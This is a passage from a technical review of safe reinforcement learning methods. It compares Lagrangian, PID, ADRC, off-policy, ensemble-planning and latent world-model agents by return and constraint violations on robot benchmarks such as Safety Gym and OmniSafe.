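$$\lambda_k=\max\Big(0,\;K_P\,g_k+K_I\sum_{j\le k}g_j+K_D\,(g_k-g_{k-1})\Big)$$

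The three constants K set the strength of the proportional, integral and derivative terms, hence the name PID. Suppose cost is at the limit and then jumps by 20. The integral term starts to grow by 20K_I per update. The proportional term adds 20K_P immediately and drops to zero once cost returns to the limit. The derivative term depends on how fast cost is rising, so it can increase the penalty while cost is still below the limit.

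In CRAX, PPO with PID control violated the limit less during training than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either method violated it. Results on Safety-Gymnasium are more mixed. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared penalty updates over whole training runs with five seeds each. On the eight tasks with wheeled robots, PID control lowered PPO's average cost per training episode on six and raised it on two. The average fell from 84 to 69 on CarButton and rose from 36 to 50 on RacecarPush. The variation between seeds was about as large as these differences or larger.

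Their own update uses active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). The target for cost starts at the agent's present cost and falls smoothly to the limit, so the weight doesn't rise sharply at the start of training. The update also keeps a running estimate of how factors other than the penalty affect cost, such as noise or a sudden change in behaviour, and compensates for them. With PPO, this version had the lowest average training cost on all eight wheeled tasks. On RacecarGoal, the average was 54 with the plain update, 49 with PID and 30 with ADRC, still above the limit of 25.

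The same experiments also measured the size of violations. The stated formula divides by the number of violating episodes, but the published figures fit only an average over all episodes. For one method on RacecarGoal, 75 per cent of episodes broke the limit and the reported violation size was 19.9. If 19.9 were the average over violating episodes, the average cost could be at most 40, but the paper gives 42.6. If the figures are averages over all episodes, PPO's mean excess cost on RacecarGoal was 31.2, 27.1 and 12.3 for the three updates.

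ADRC gains some of its extra safety by giving up return. On the Hopper velocity task, the average return of TRPO fell from 1,448 with PID to 1,081 with ADRC, and its average cost fell from 24.4 to 12.0. PID already kept the average cost under the limit, so the higher return was achievable without exceeding it.

In *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) start the penalty before average cost reaches the limit. For each batch of episodes, they compute the ordinary average cost and a second average that gives more weight to episodes with high returns. The penalty switches on when the sum of the two exceeds the limit. If every episode has the same cost, this happens when average cost passes half the limit. If the most rewarding episodes are also the most dangerous, it happens at a lower average cost. On the Ant velocity task, this method cut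 the share of updates with cost above the limit from 38.7 per cent for PPO-Lagrangian to 6.7 per cent, with almost the same final return (3,200 against 3,206). On Walker2d, the share fell from 41.7 to 13.0 per cent. A simpler variant with a fixed safety margin still exceeded the limit in 24.8 per cent of updates on Ant, so starting early accounts for only part of the gain. Their Safety-Gymnasium experiments cover only velocity tasks, and CPO's record shows that success on those may not carry over to navigation.

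### First-order and off-policy methods

First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space (FOCOPS), from 2020, shares CPO's aim of taking limited steps that respect the cost limit. CPO finds each step by using linear approximations of reward and cost and a quadratic approximation of the distance between policies. FOCOPS first finds the best nearby policy, assuming the probability of every action in every state can be set freely. This policy has an explicit formula that raises the probability of high-reward actions and lowers that of high-cost ones. FOCOPS then trains the policy network towards it with ordinary gradients, adjusting a penalty weight in the formula much as a Lagrangian method does. Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization (P3O) adds a penalty to PPO's objective that applies only when the cost constraint is broken.

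Both methods are still on-policy. SAC-Lagrangian adds a cost penalty to Soft Actor-Critic, an off-policy algorithm that learns from a replay buffer. It trains one set of networks to predict future reward and another to predict future cost, and the policy favours actions for which predicted reward minus λ times predicted cost is high. Researchers have adapted the related algorithms Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG) and TD3, its more stable successor, in the same way.

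Constrained Variational Policy Optimization (CVPO, 2022) also learns from a replay buffer but splits each update into two stages. The first stage uses the learned predictions to calculate improved action probabilities that satisfy the cost limit and stay within a set distance of the current policy. Calculating them is a convex problem, so a solver can find the right penalty weight directly instead of adjusting it over many updates. The second stage trains the policy network to imitate those probabilities.

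The table shows final results on two navigation tasks, taken from OmniSafe's on-policy page and its *Off-Policy Algorithms*. The cost limit is 25 throughout, and the figures after ± are standard deviations.

| Method | Steps | PointGoal1 return | PointGoal1 cost | CarGoal1 return | CarGoal1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10 million | 13.0 ± 7.0 | 25.8 ± 35.0 | 13.3 ± 9.3 | 21.7 ± 32.1 |
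| TRPO-Lagrangian | 10 million | 18.5 ± 3.8 | 23.0 ± 8.5 | 27.0 ± 1.8 | 26.8 ± 5.6 |
| PPO with PID | 10 million | 8.4 ± 3.4 | 25.7 ± 7.8 | 10.6 ± 2.5 | 30.7 ± 7.5 |
| TRPO with PID | 10 million | 19.2 ± 3.9 | 21.4 ± 7.0 | 25.5 ± 1.3 | 28.9 ± 7.7 |
| CPO | 10 million | 20.5 ± 1.4 | 28.8 ± 7.8 | 25.5 ± 2.7 | 43.3 ± 14.4 |
| FOCOPS | 10 million | 15.0 ± 9.0 | 33.7 ± 42.2 | 15.2 ± 10.8 | 31.7 ± 93.5 |
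| P3O | 10 million | 1.6 ± 3.0 | 31.1 ± 80.0 | −1.1 ± 6.9 | 50.6 ± 99.2 |
| DDPG-Lagrangian | 3 million | 17.2 ± 10.0 | 20.3 ± 31.6 | 22.8 ± 8.8 | 17.3 ± 21.4 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 3 million | 21.5 ± 7.0 | 19.2 ± 9.7 | 10.8 ± 11.3 | 22.7 ± 28.9 |
| TD3-Lagrangian | 3 million | 25.3 ± 2.7 | 28.0 ± 15.8 | 7.3 ± 5.3 | 33.8 ± 31.0 |
| TD3 with PID | 3 million | 18.8 ± 7.9 | 12.2 ± 9.4 | 27.3 ± 4.5 | 9.5 ± 12.2 |

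Among the methods within the limit, SAC-Lagrangian had the highest return on PointGoal1 and TD3 with PID had the highest on CarGoal1. Both used less than a third of the on-policy methods' data. But the best off-policy method differed between the tasks, and choosing it after seeing the results makes off-policy methods as a group look better than they are. SAC-Lagrangian's lead over TRPO with PID on PointGoal1 was 2.2, much less than its standard deviation of 7.0.

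OmniSafe's on-policy results also include methods that end an episode once it has used up its cost allowance. This cutoff guarantees the cost figure whatever the policy has learned, so these methods are fair baselines only if the real robot will also be switched off at that point. They appear to perform best on the harder navigation tasks. On PointGoal2, for example, the TRPO version has a return of 8.6 at a cost of 25.00 ± 0.00, while TRPO-Lagrangian has 4.6 at 26.0.

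These final results leave out the unsafe steps agents took during training. Zhang and colleagues' training figures suggest that reusing data, as off-policy methods do, doesn't by itself make each episode safer. On RacecarGoal, average cost per training episode was 41 for DDPG-Lagrangian, 43 for TD3-Lagrangian, 44 for TRPO-Lagrangian and 54 for PPO-Lagrangian. On CarButton, the two off-policy methods averaged 83 and 87, about the same as PPO-Lagrangian and nearly twice TRPO-Lagrangian's 45. Any reduction in total violations from reusing data therefore has to come from shorter training.

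### What very long training shows

CRAX, from June 2026, runs fast enough on graphics processors to test model-free methods with almost unlimited data. Tomilin and colleagues trained plain PPO and seven safe methods for 500 million steps, with ten seeds, on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. A method won one of these 24 settings if it had the highest return among those with an average cost below 25.

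No method dominated. P3O and FOCOPS won the most settings, with eight and six, and met the cost limit in 17 and 20. PPO-Lagrangian was the safest, meeting the limit in 23 of the 24 settings and exceeding it by 0.3 in the other, but it won only two. Its cost was often well below the limit. On the second level of the Point Goal task, for example, it had a return of 16.7 at a cost of 7.3, while FOCOPS had a return of 73.3 at a cost of 24.6.

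FOCOPS did well at navigation but poorly at walking and running. On the easiest level of the path task for the two-legged robot, its return was 877, compared with 8,974 for PPO-Lagrangian. The strict cost threshold also affects the count of wins. On the easiest Point Goal task, FOCOPS had the highest return among the safe methods, 37.2, but its cost of 25.1 was slightly over the threshold, so PPO-Lagrangian won with a return of 34.3. FOCOPS would have won under a rule that allowed for noise.

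Of the four methods that Tomilin and colleagues tracked during training on the easiest level, P3O learned fastest but also violated the limit most. Its average reward efficiency was 0.59, against 0.51 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.48 for PPO with PID, and it beat both on five of the eight tasks. On the humanoid velocity task, it exceeded the limit by more than 25 on average over all of training. FOCOPS was the most efficient on three tasks and barely learned three others. All four methods broke the limit noticeably during training on Point Push and Point Circle. Even plain PPO ended below 25 on two other tasks, so none of the four ever broke the limit there, and a benchmark that includes such tasks will make any method look safer than it is.

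In a separate test on four tasks, SAC-Lagrangian met the limit every time, and neither it nor PPO-Lagrangian was better overall. This is consistent with the advantage of off-policy methods in OmniSafe's results, because an agent with 500 million steps has little need to reuse data. The test doesn't show which method would be ahead after one million steps. P3O's results are harder to reconcile, since it has the most wins in CRAX but learned almost nothing on the two tasks in the OmniSafe table. The tasks, the number of steps and the code all differ between the two, so a poor P3O result from one library is weak evidence against the method.

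### Which baselines a fair test needs

In a training run of one million steps, PPO-Lagrangian gets only 33 rounds of learning with the 30,000-step batches that Ray and colleagues used. OmniSafe's example settings for runs of this length reduce the batch from 20,000 steps to 2,048, which allows nearly 500 rounds. With either batch size, PPO-Lagrangian discards each batch after learning from it, whereas SAC-Lagrangian keeps its data and, in CRAX, trained on each transition 16 times on average. Model-based agents also reuse their data, so they would probably beat PPO-Lagrangian in a run of this length even if their models contributed nothing.

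The most important baseline is an off-policy method given the same number of real environment steps as the model-based method. SAC-Lagrangian is the obvious first choice, along with a version of SAC or TD3 that uses PID control, because their ranking varies by task. CVPO also belongs in the comparison because it reuses data and handles the cost limit differently. OmniSafe's off-policy results don't include it, so researchers need another implementation.

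Model-free baselines have to work properly. In the experiments of Yu and colleagues, SAC-Lagrangian ended with a cost of 42.5 on the Ant velocity task and 43.7 on HalfCheetah. OmniSafe's published figures for the same method and limit are 5.7 and 0.0. A new method that stays under the limit looks clearly safer than SAC-Lagrangian if compared with the results from Yu and colleagues, but no safer if compared with OmniSafe's.

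On-policy methods are still useful as a reference for what longer training can achieve. Results from 2019 and from OmniSafe favor TRPO-Lagrangian over PPO-Lagrangian, and FOCOPS is worth including because it has reached high returns on navigation tasks. Both TRPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS should run for their usual 10 million steps, with total training cost reported at one million steps and at the end.

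The most informative baseline is the model-based agent with its model removed and everything else kept: the replay buffer, the networks that predict future reward and cost, the penalty rule and the random steps at the start. This baseline should also get as many training updates per real step as the full agent, because model-based agents often do far more computation on the same data. If the full agent still meets the reward and cost thresholds together with less total safety cost during training, the model is the likely reason.

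## Assessing methods that use ensemble dynamics models

In the first Safety Gym results for ensemble methods, in 2020, Liu and colleagues' planner learned PointGoal1 in about 10,000 steps, while TRPO-Lagrangian took 4 million. However, the two methods were not solving quite the same problem, and the published results don't include TRPO-Lagrangian's total violations during training. A later Safety Gym comparison that counted violations for both model-based and model-free methods found a much smaller advantage for the model-based side.

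### Planning with the constrained cross-entropy method

Liu and colleagues' planner chooses each action with an adapted form of the constrained cross-entropy method (CCE) instead of a policy network. Min Wen and Ufuk Topcu developed CCE to tune policy parameters. At each real step, the planner draws 500 sequences of eight actions from a normal distribution and runs each through every network in the ensemble (four networks for Point, five for Car). A sequence is feasible if its predicted cost is zero. The planner keeps 12 sequences, called elites. These are the feasible sequences with the highest predicted return or, if none is feasible, the sequences with the lowest predicted cost. The planner then refits the distribution to the elites and draws again. The search ends after about eight rounds, or sooner if the elites become nearly identical, and the robot carries out the first action of the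 best sequence.

Suppose a hazard lies between the robot and the goal. In the first round, the sequences with the highest return go straight across, and the planner rejects them as unsafe. The elites are sequences that happened to veer to one side. The next 500 sequences resemble these, so some go around the hazard more efficiently. Each network simulates about 32,000 steps for every step the robot takes.

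The choice of elites matters most when few sequences are safe. Suppose only four of the 500 are feasible. Liu and colleagues' planner refits the distribution to those four alone. Ma and colleagues' version of CCE ranks by reward only when it has a full set of feasible elites, so it would take the 12 sequences with the lowest cost, eight of them unsafe. An ordinary cross-entropy planner that subtracts a large penalty for each violation would also select eight unsafe elites. These last two planners then draw their next sequences around an average that the unsafe elites have shifted towards the hazard.

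A policy trained with a cost limit of 25 per episode can use that allowance to take shortcuts that violate constraints. This planner searches for actions predicted to cause no violations in the next eight steps, regardless of what happened earlier in the episode, and does not account for anything beyond those steps.

Putting feasibility before reward can also leave a robot stuck. *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-dimensional task in which the agent could reach the goal only by leaving its lane or crossing a forbidden region. CCE respected both constraints in all 40 episodes but never reached the goal, because staying put was always feasible. A planner that weighed violations against progress always reached the goal but frequently violated the constraints. The Goal tasks in Safety Gym rarely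 force this choice, since a robot can usually drive around a hazard, but a planner that plans only a few steps ahead may not find the way around.

### Allowing for errors in the model

Ensemble planners differ mainly in how they turn several predictions into one cost. Let c_{b,t} be the cost that network b predicts for planned step t, with B networks in total. Leaving out the discounts that each method applies to later steps, the four scores are

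$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{CCE:}\quad & \sum_t \frac{1}{B}\sum_b c_{b,t} & \qquad \text{RCE:}\quad & \sum_t \max_b c_{b,t}\\
\text{SafeLOOP:}\quad & \max_b \sum_t c_{b,t} & \qquad \text{CAP:}\quad & \sum_t \big(\bar c_t+\kappa u_t\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

where c̄_t is the expected cost at step t. RCE, the robust cross-entropy method, is the version that Liu and colleagues propose. Suppose one of four networks predicts a collision at step 3, another predicts one at step 5, and the other two predict none. CCE scores the plan at 0.5, SafeLOOP at 1 and RCE at 2. If the limit is zero, all three reject it. The choice of score therefore matters only when the planner tolerates some predicted cost, or when every plan looks unsafe and it has to pick the least bad.

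In that second case, RCE penalizes early violations much more heavily than late ones. Liu and colleagues multiply predicted cost by 0.4 for each further step into the future, so a collision on the first step counts as 1, while collisions on all seven later steps add up to only 0.67. The planner will therefore choose a plan with seven later collisions over a plan with one immediate collision. Replanning after every step reduces the danger, because the robot may find a way out before the later collisions happen.

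SafeLOOP extends the planner's view of reward beyond the planned steps. Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, combine a planner with the reward predictions of Soft Actor-Critic. The resulting agent is called LOOP, and SafeLOOP is its constrained version. The planner maximises

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t r_t+\gamma^H \hat V(s_H)$$

where H is the number of planned steps and V̂(s_H) is the learned estimate of all reward after the last one. Sikchi and colleagues prove a bound on how far such a planner falls short of the best policy. As H grows, errors in V̂ matter less and errors in the model matter more. The planner also has to stay close to the policy network that Soft Actor-Critic is training, because V̂ is accurate only for behaviour like that policy's. It does so by drawing its first sequences partly from the policy network and partly from its own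 previous plan. V̂ covers only reward, so SafeLOOP's cost constraint still ends at step H.

CAP (conservative and adaptive penalty), by Ma and colleagues, uses an adjustable uncertainty penalty, κu. For vector observations, each network predicts a range of possible next states, and u is the width of the widest range. For camera images, u measures how much several small networks disagree about the model's next internal state.

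Such a penalty may not keep a robot away from hazards. *Learning from World Feedback* (2026) argues that a model's uncertainty is not necessarily higher where collisions happen, because collisions occur only in a narrow range of situations right beside obstacles, while uncertainty varies smoothly and is high wherever the model has seen little data. In the paper's example, uncertainty was high in open space, while lidar-based signals rose at the edges of obstacles. A planner that penalises uncertainty would then avoid harmless open space without staying any further from obstacles. The objection applies most directly to agents whose only sign of danger is uncertainty. CAP also predicts cost, so it can still recognise hazards that the model has learned, but it may lose return by being cautious in the wrong places.

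*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) later gave the worst-case approach a firmer basis by drawing a set of plausible models and requiring the policy to satisfy the constraint in all of them. If the model's uncertainty estimates are accurate, this guarantees safety in the real environment with high probability. RCE has no such guarantee, because four or five networks trained on overlapping data can all make the same mistake.

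### Early comparisons on Safety Gym

Liu and colleagues tested RCE in 2020 on the Goal tasks with three seeds per method. RCE began with 5,000 steps of random actions and converged on PointGoal1 after about 5,000 more. TRPO-Lagrangian used 4 million steps, about 400 times as many. The paper gives a factor of 40, which doesn't match its step counts. The planners worked from the relative positions of objects instead of lidar readings, which makes the dynamics easier to learn.

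The only published violation counts from these experiments are for planners. The table gives the number of unsafe steps in the first 10,000 steps of training, averaged over seeds. The two comparison planners use the same networks as RCE but subtract a penalty from the reward for each predicted violation. One searches with the ordinary cross-entropy method, and the other picks the best of 5,000 random sequences.

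| Task | RCE | Cross-entropy with penalty | Random search with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 16 | 184 | 169 |
| PointGoal2 | 231 | 746 | 601 |
| CarGoal1 | 7 | 104 | 139 |
| CarGoal2 | 96 | 578 | 509 |

RCE took 3 to 15 times fewer unsafe steps than the same search with a penalty. Both used the same model, so the difference comes from how the planner handles predicted violations. On PointGoal2, even RCE had a cost rate of 0.023, close to the 0.025 that the usual limit of 25 allows, although its target was zero.

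Liu and colleagues report only that TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO had several orders of magnitude more violations. They gave the model-free methods a cost limit of 10, so a TRPO-Lagrangian run of 4 million steps exactly at the limit would contain 40,000 unsafe steps. This rough estimate is 2,500 times RCE's 16, but the two numbers cover very different lengths of training. Comparing the methods over the same 10,000 steps would mean little, because TRPO-Lagrangian collected 30,000 steps before its first update. It is also unclear whether the 16 includes violations from the 5,000 random steps.

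Liu and colleagues report final return and cost only as curves. RCE ended with the lowest cost of all the methods and a slightly lower return than the less safe planners. When they lowered the cost limit for TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO on PointGoal2, return fell steeply, and neither method came close to RCE's return at a similar cost. The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of using a model, because neither TRPO-Lagrangian nor CPO reuses its data.

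The first SafeLOOP experiments have the same weakness. On Point and Car navigation tasks, Sikchi and colleagues found that SafeLOOP reached higher returns than CPO and PPO-Lagrangian with orders of magnitude less data, and found a low-cost policy sooner. Without its planner, LOOP is Soft Actor-Critic. When Sikchi and colleagues compared the two on ordinary locomotion and manipulation tasks, LOOP learned from far fewer steps, which is good evidence that planning with a model helps an agent earn reward. They didn't run the equivalent test for safety, a comparison of SafeLOOP with SAC-Lagrangian.

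### Training a policy on predicted data

An agent can also use an ensemble to produce training data for an ordinary policy. *Model-based Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via a Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithm* (Jayant and Bhatnagar, 2022) does this with PPO-Lagrangian, in a method called MBPPO-Lagrangian. The agent collects real episodes, trains eight networks on them, and then runs PPO-Lagrangian on simulated stretches of 80 steps, picking one of the networks at random for each step. After each update, it tests the new policy in the six most accurate networks. If the policy has improved in at least four of them, the agent keeps training in simulation. Otherwise it collects new data from the real environment.

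Short simulations keep prediction errors from building up, but they also make a policy look safer than it is. Episodes in these experiments lasted 750 steps with a cost limit of 18, and an 80-step simulation contains only part of an episode's cost. Scaling the limit down in proportion gives 1.9 per simulation. Jayant and Bhatnagar found that policies trained to this figure still broke the real limit, because the model's cost estimates were also wrong. They instead multiplied the limit by 0.02, which allows a predicted cost of 0.36 per simulation. A smaller factor lowers cost further but reduces return too much. The safety of the final policy therefore depends on a factor that someone has to find by trial and error, and each trial on a real robot would add more violations.

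The methods were compared on PointGoal and CarGoal with 15 hazards and eight seeds. MBPPO-Lagrangian took 450,000 steps to match the final return of PPO-Lagrangian, which needed about 2 million. It had about 60 per cent fewer total violations up to convergence than PPO-Lagrangian, and its final policies met the safety limit on both tasks.

Together, these two results imply that MBPPO-Lagrangian was less safe per step than PPO-Lagrangian. It had 40 per cent as many violations in 22 per cent as many steps, or about 1.8 times as many violations per step. Jayant and Bhatnagar also describe the method as three to four times more sample-efficient, which would make the ratio 1.2 to 1.6. Using a model reduced total violations by shortening training, but the higher rate of violations offset part of the reduction. This comparison isolates the model's effect better than the one with RCE, because PPO-Lagrangian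 is roughly MBPPO-Lagrangian without its model. It doesn't show whether an off-policy method would have reduced violations as much.

SafeLOOP had a similar number of violations in the same experiments but a lower return. It was also much slower. Jayant and Bhatnagar report that 450,000 steps took about 3 minutes with PPO-Lagrangian, 6 hours with MBPPO-Lagrangian and 51 hours with SafeLOOP. The gap is somewhat exaggerated because the model-free methods collected data on eight processors at once, but most of MBPPO-Lagrangian's time went into training the model. Two days of computing may be worthwhile if it means fewer collisions for a robot that could break expensive equipment. However, SafeLOOP took about 0.4 seconds per step, which could be too slow for a robot that has to react quickly.

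Neither ensemble method, SafeLOOP or MBPPO-Lagrangian, learned DoggoGoal1. Both ended with returns slightly below zero, while PPO reached 21.3 and PPO-Lagrangian 1.6. Doggo's twelve controls make its dynamics hard to predict, and Jayant and Bhatnagar suggest that the constraint adds to the difficulty because a cautious agent gathers less varied data for its model. In their PointGoal experiments, the model's error on held-out data fell faster when the agent ignored cost.

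### OmniSafe's results after one million steps

OmniSafe's *Model-based Algorithms* page compares planners more directly, because one library ran them all for the same number of steps. The cost limit is 1 per episode, and the benchmark script uses five seeds. PETS (the ensemble planner Chua and colleagues introduced in 2018) and LOOP both ignore cost.

| Method | PointGoal1 return | PointGoal1 cost | CarGoal1 return | CarGoal1 cost |
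|---|---|---|---|---|
| PETS | 27.66 ± 0.07 | 49.16 ± 2.69 | 33.07 ± 1.33 | 61.20 ± 7.23 |
| LOOP | 25.08 ± 1.47 | 55.23 ± 2.64 | 25.41 ± 1.23 | 62.64 ± 8.34 |
| SafeLOOP | 22.94 ± 0.72 | 0.04 ± 0.07 | 22.09 ± 0.30 | 0.16 ± 0.15 |
| CCE | 24.98 ± 0.05 | 1.87 ± 1.27 | 27.60 ± 1.21 | 1.03 ± 0.29 |
| RCE | 25.39 ± 0.28 | 2.46 ± 0.58 | 29.08 ± 1.63 | 1.02 ± 0.88 |
| CAP | 9.45 ± 8.62 | 0.64 ± 0.77 | 23.33 ± 6.34 | 0.48 ± 0.17 |

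A good model makes an agent safe only if the agent uses it to avoid cost. PETS has the highest return on both tasks but spends about 5 or 6 per cent of its steps in unsafe interactions. Adding a constraint removes nearly all of that cost and lowers return modestly. On PointGoal1, SafeLOOP's return is 2.1 points below LOOP's 25.1, while its cost is almost nothing, compared with 55 for LOOP.

CCE and RCE both average above the limit on PointGoal1 and just above it on CarGoal1. The excess is small in absolute terms, since 2.46 unsafe steps per episode is about a tenth of the usual limit of 25, but under a limit of 1 both methods count as infeasible. They may exceed the limit because both planners check only predicted cost, so no penalty weight rises in response to real violations. That can't be the whole explanation, because SafeLOOP doesn't adjust to measured cost either and stays far below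 the limit.

RCE judges plans by the worst-case prediction among its networks, while CCE uses the average, so RCE should be more cautious. Yet RCE's average cost was higher than CCE's on PointGoal1 and practically the same on CarGoal1. The PointGoal1 difference of 0.59 is smaller than the spread of CCE's own results, so it doesn't establish that RCE is less safe, but the table also provides no evidence that the worst-case rule makes plans safer.

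CAP stays within the limit on PointGoal1, but its return is only 9.45, compared with 24.98 for CCE. The spread of 8.62 suggests that some runs learned the task and others barely did. The update rule for κ may be responsible, because κ changes in proportion to the gap between an episode's cost and the limit. With a limit of 1, an episode with a cost of 30 raises κ by 29 units, while an episode with no unsafe steps lowers it by only one. After a single unlucky layout, κ would therefore need 29 clean episodes to recover, and during that time the planner would avoid everything unfamiliar. With a limit of 25, the same bad episode would raise κ by 5 units, and one clean episode would more than cancel the increase.

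The planners' results are much better than OmniSafe's model-free results. On PointGoal1, RCE's return of 25.4 exceeds the 21.5 that SAC-Lagrangian reached after 3 million steps, with about an eighth of the cost. However, the planners ran in special variants of the environments, so the two sets of results differ in more than method.

These are all final values, and the table does not report unsafe steps during training. If SafeLOOP and RCE had taken unsafe steps at their final rates throughout training, their thousand episodes on PointGoal1 would have contained about 40 and 2,460 unsafe steps, respectively. The real totals are probably higher because a planner starts with a poor model, but the table does not show by how much.

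### Training violations outside Safety Gym navigation

Ma and colleagues did count violations during training, but on two other tasks. In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner has to stay below a speed limit. In Car-Racing, the agent drives from images and incurs cost whenever a wheel skids. The last column of each table below gives the number of training episodes that broke the limit. There are 100 episodes in every 100,000 steps.

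| HalfCheetah (limit 152) | Steps | Return | Final cost | Violating episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAP | 100,000 | 1,456 | 144.3 | 1.7 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 100,000 | 670 | 97.6 | 0 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1 million | 1,437 | 150.7 | 108 |
| FOCOPS | 100,000 | 456 | 84.6 | 0 |
| FOCOPS | 1 million | 1,591 | 160.2 | 203 |

| Car-Racing (limit 0) | Steps | Return | Final cost | Violating episodes |
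|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAP | 200,000 | 21.7 | 0.4 | 93 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 200,000 | −3.2 | 0.3 | 101 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1 million | −3.2 | 0.0 | 101 |
| FOCOPS | 200,000 | 16.2 | 3.9 | 172 |
| FOCOPS | 1 million | 23.4 | 0.8 | 581 |

On HalfCheetah, CAP learned faster than PPO-Lagrangian and was safer per episode. It broke the speed limit in under 2 per cent of its episodes, while PPO-Lagrangian did so in 11 per cent and ended with about the same return. When compared at 100,000 steps, however, the model-free agents were safer than CAP, because they had not yet learned to run fast enough to break the limit. On Car-Racing, CAP violated the limit in nearly half its episodes. PPO-Lagrangian stopped violating it after the first 200,000 steps, but only because it was not driving properly, and its return was below the 3.9 of a random policy. An episode with one skid also counts the same as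 an episode with a hundred.

The adaptive weight was important to CAP's results. With κ fixed at a low value, the planner kept breaking the limits, and with κ fixed at 10, it hardly learned either task. On small grid worlds, where Ma and colleagues could compute the best policy for each model exactly, CAP found near-optimal policies in 100 simulations without any violations.

The largest reduction in training samples comes from *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization* (Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner, 2021), which trains CPO on predicted data. The method uses the disagreement between networks to decide how far to trust the model. It ends a simulated sequence once the accumulated disagreement reaches a set limit, and it trains the agent on a larger share of real data when average disagreement is high. On three tasks with simulated running robots, it matched model-free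 results with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

Zanger and colleagues also measured the total cost incurred before an agent had a feasible policy with a given return, which is close to the joint crossing. On a task where a four-legged robot runs between walls, the total was 18,000 for their method and at least 385,000 for CPO and the two Lagrangian baselines. On a circular track, it was 107,000 against at least 1.5 million. The reduction was much smaller on a HalfCheetah task, with 58,000 against 100,000 for CPO. Their method kept to the limit slightly less well than the baselines during training, so these reductions, too, come from shorter training and not from safer behaviour at each step. It also had an advantage over the baselines, because it calculated the cost of simulated states from the known cost function instead of learning it. The averages are over four seeds for the new method and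 two for each baseline.

Neither set of results comes from Safety Gym navigation, and the gains may not carry over. Zanger and colleagues found that their method performed poorly on Safety Gym. They attribute this to strongly correlated sensor readings and to the robot's partial view of its surroundings, which means the current observation alone isn't enough to predict what happens next. They propose, among other remedies, models that take past observations into account.

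## Assessing agents that learn in latent world models

A latent world model carries a memory from step to step, so it can use past observations, and it can also learn from camera images. The main agents of this kind tested on these suites are LAMBDA, Safe SLAC and SafeDreamer. In their published tests, all three usually learned low-cost policies from images within one or two million steps. Much less is known about how many unsafe steps they took during training. Only the LAMBDA paper lists cost rates for each task, and on five of its six tasks the average training episode exceeded the cost limit.

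### How an agent trains inside its model

LAMBDA and SafeDreamer both use a recurrent state-space model, the design behind the Dreamer series of agents. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes its two parts, a recurrent state h that carries information forward and a random variable z that represents what remains uncertain. With o for the image and a for the action, each step works as follows:

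$$h_t=f(h_{t-1},z_{t-1},a_{t-1}) \qquad z_t\sim q(z_t\mid h_t,o_t) \qquad \hat z_t\sim p(z_t\mid h_t)$$

The network q infers z from the memory h and the current image, while p predicts z from the memory alone. Training makes their distributions over z more similar, so that p can eventually replace q when there is no image. If the robot turns away from a hazard, the camera no longer shows it, but h can still record that the hazard is behind the robot. The model can then predict that reversing will incur cost.

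Other networks learn to reconstruct the image and predict reward and cost from h and z. The policy trains on sequences predicted by the model, called imagined rollouts, which usually last 15 steps and contain no images. Fifteen steps cover only a small part of an episode, so a cost critic V estimates what comes after them. The agent works backwards through each rollout to get a long-term cost:

$$C_t=c_t+\gamma\big[(1-w)\,V(s_{t+1})+w\,C_{t+1}\big]$$

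Here s is the combined state (h and z), γ is the discount factor, and C at the last imagined step is the critic's estimate. With w at 0.95, the calculation relies mostly on the predicted costs, and on the critic for costs further in the future. The same calculation applies to reward.

After each real episode of 1,000 steps, LAMBDA makes 100 updates. Each update simulates 15 steps from each of 1,600 stored states in five versions of the model, which adds up to 12 million simulated steps for every real episode. As and colleagues report that training for a million real steps takes about 18 hours on one graphics processor, although a physical Point robot would need only about half an hour of driving to complete them.

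### LAMBDA

LAMBDA draws its five versions of the model from an approximate posterior, a probability distribution over the network weights that fit the data. It gets this distribution cheaply, by tracking the average and spread of the weights as training changes them, instead of training five separate networks. Its policy solves

$$\max_\pi\,\max_{p\in\mathcal P} J(\pi,p)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{p\in\mathcal P} J_c(\pi,p)\le d$$

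where 𝒫 is the set of plausible models, and J and J_c are the policy's return and cost under a given model. The two estimates can come from different models. If one model predicts a goal behind an obstacle and another predicts a collision on the way there, LAMBDA counts both the goal and the collision. It will look for a route to the goal that all five models consider safe enough.

As and colleagues tested LAMBDA on six Safety Gym tasks with front-camera images, five seeds and a cost limit of 25. The table gives their results, with final return and cost averaged over ten test episodes. The last column is the cost rate multiplied by the number of steps.

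| Task | Steps | Final return | Final cost | Cost rate | Total training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 1 million | 18.8 | 11.2 | 0.034 | 34,000 |
| PointGoal2 | 1 million | 13.3 | 9.1 | 0.043 | 43,000 |
| CarGoal1 | 1 million | 16.7 | 23.1 | 0.036 | 36,000 |
| PointPush1 | 2 million | 0.3 | 21.4 | 0.017 | 34,000 |
| PointButton1 | 2 million | 5.4 | 21.7 | 0.038 | 76,000 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 2 million | 5.9 | 11.4 | 0.046 | 92,000 |

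Every final policy met the cost limit, but the average training episode exceeded it, with a cost rate above 0.025, on every task except PointPush1, where the robot barely learned the task. On PointGoal2, the final policy had a cost of 9.1, while training episodes averaged 43. As and colleagues acknowledge this gap and describe satisfying the constraints throughout training as an open question.

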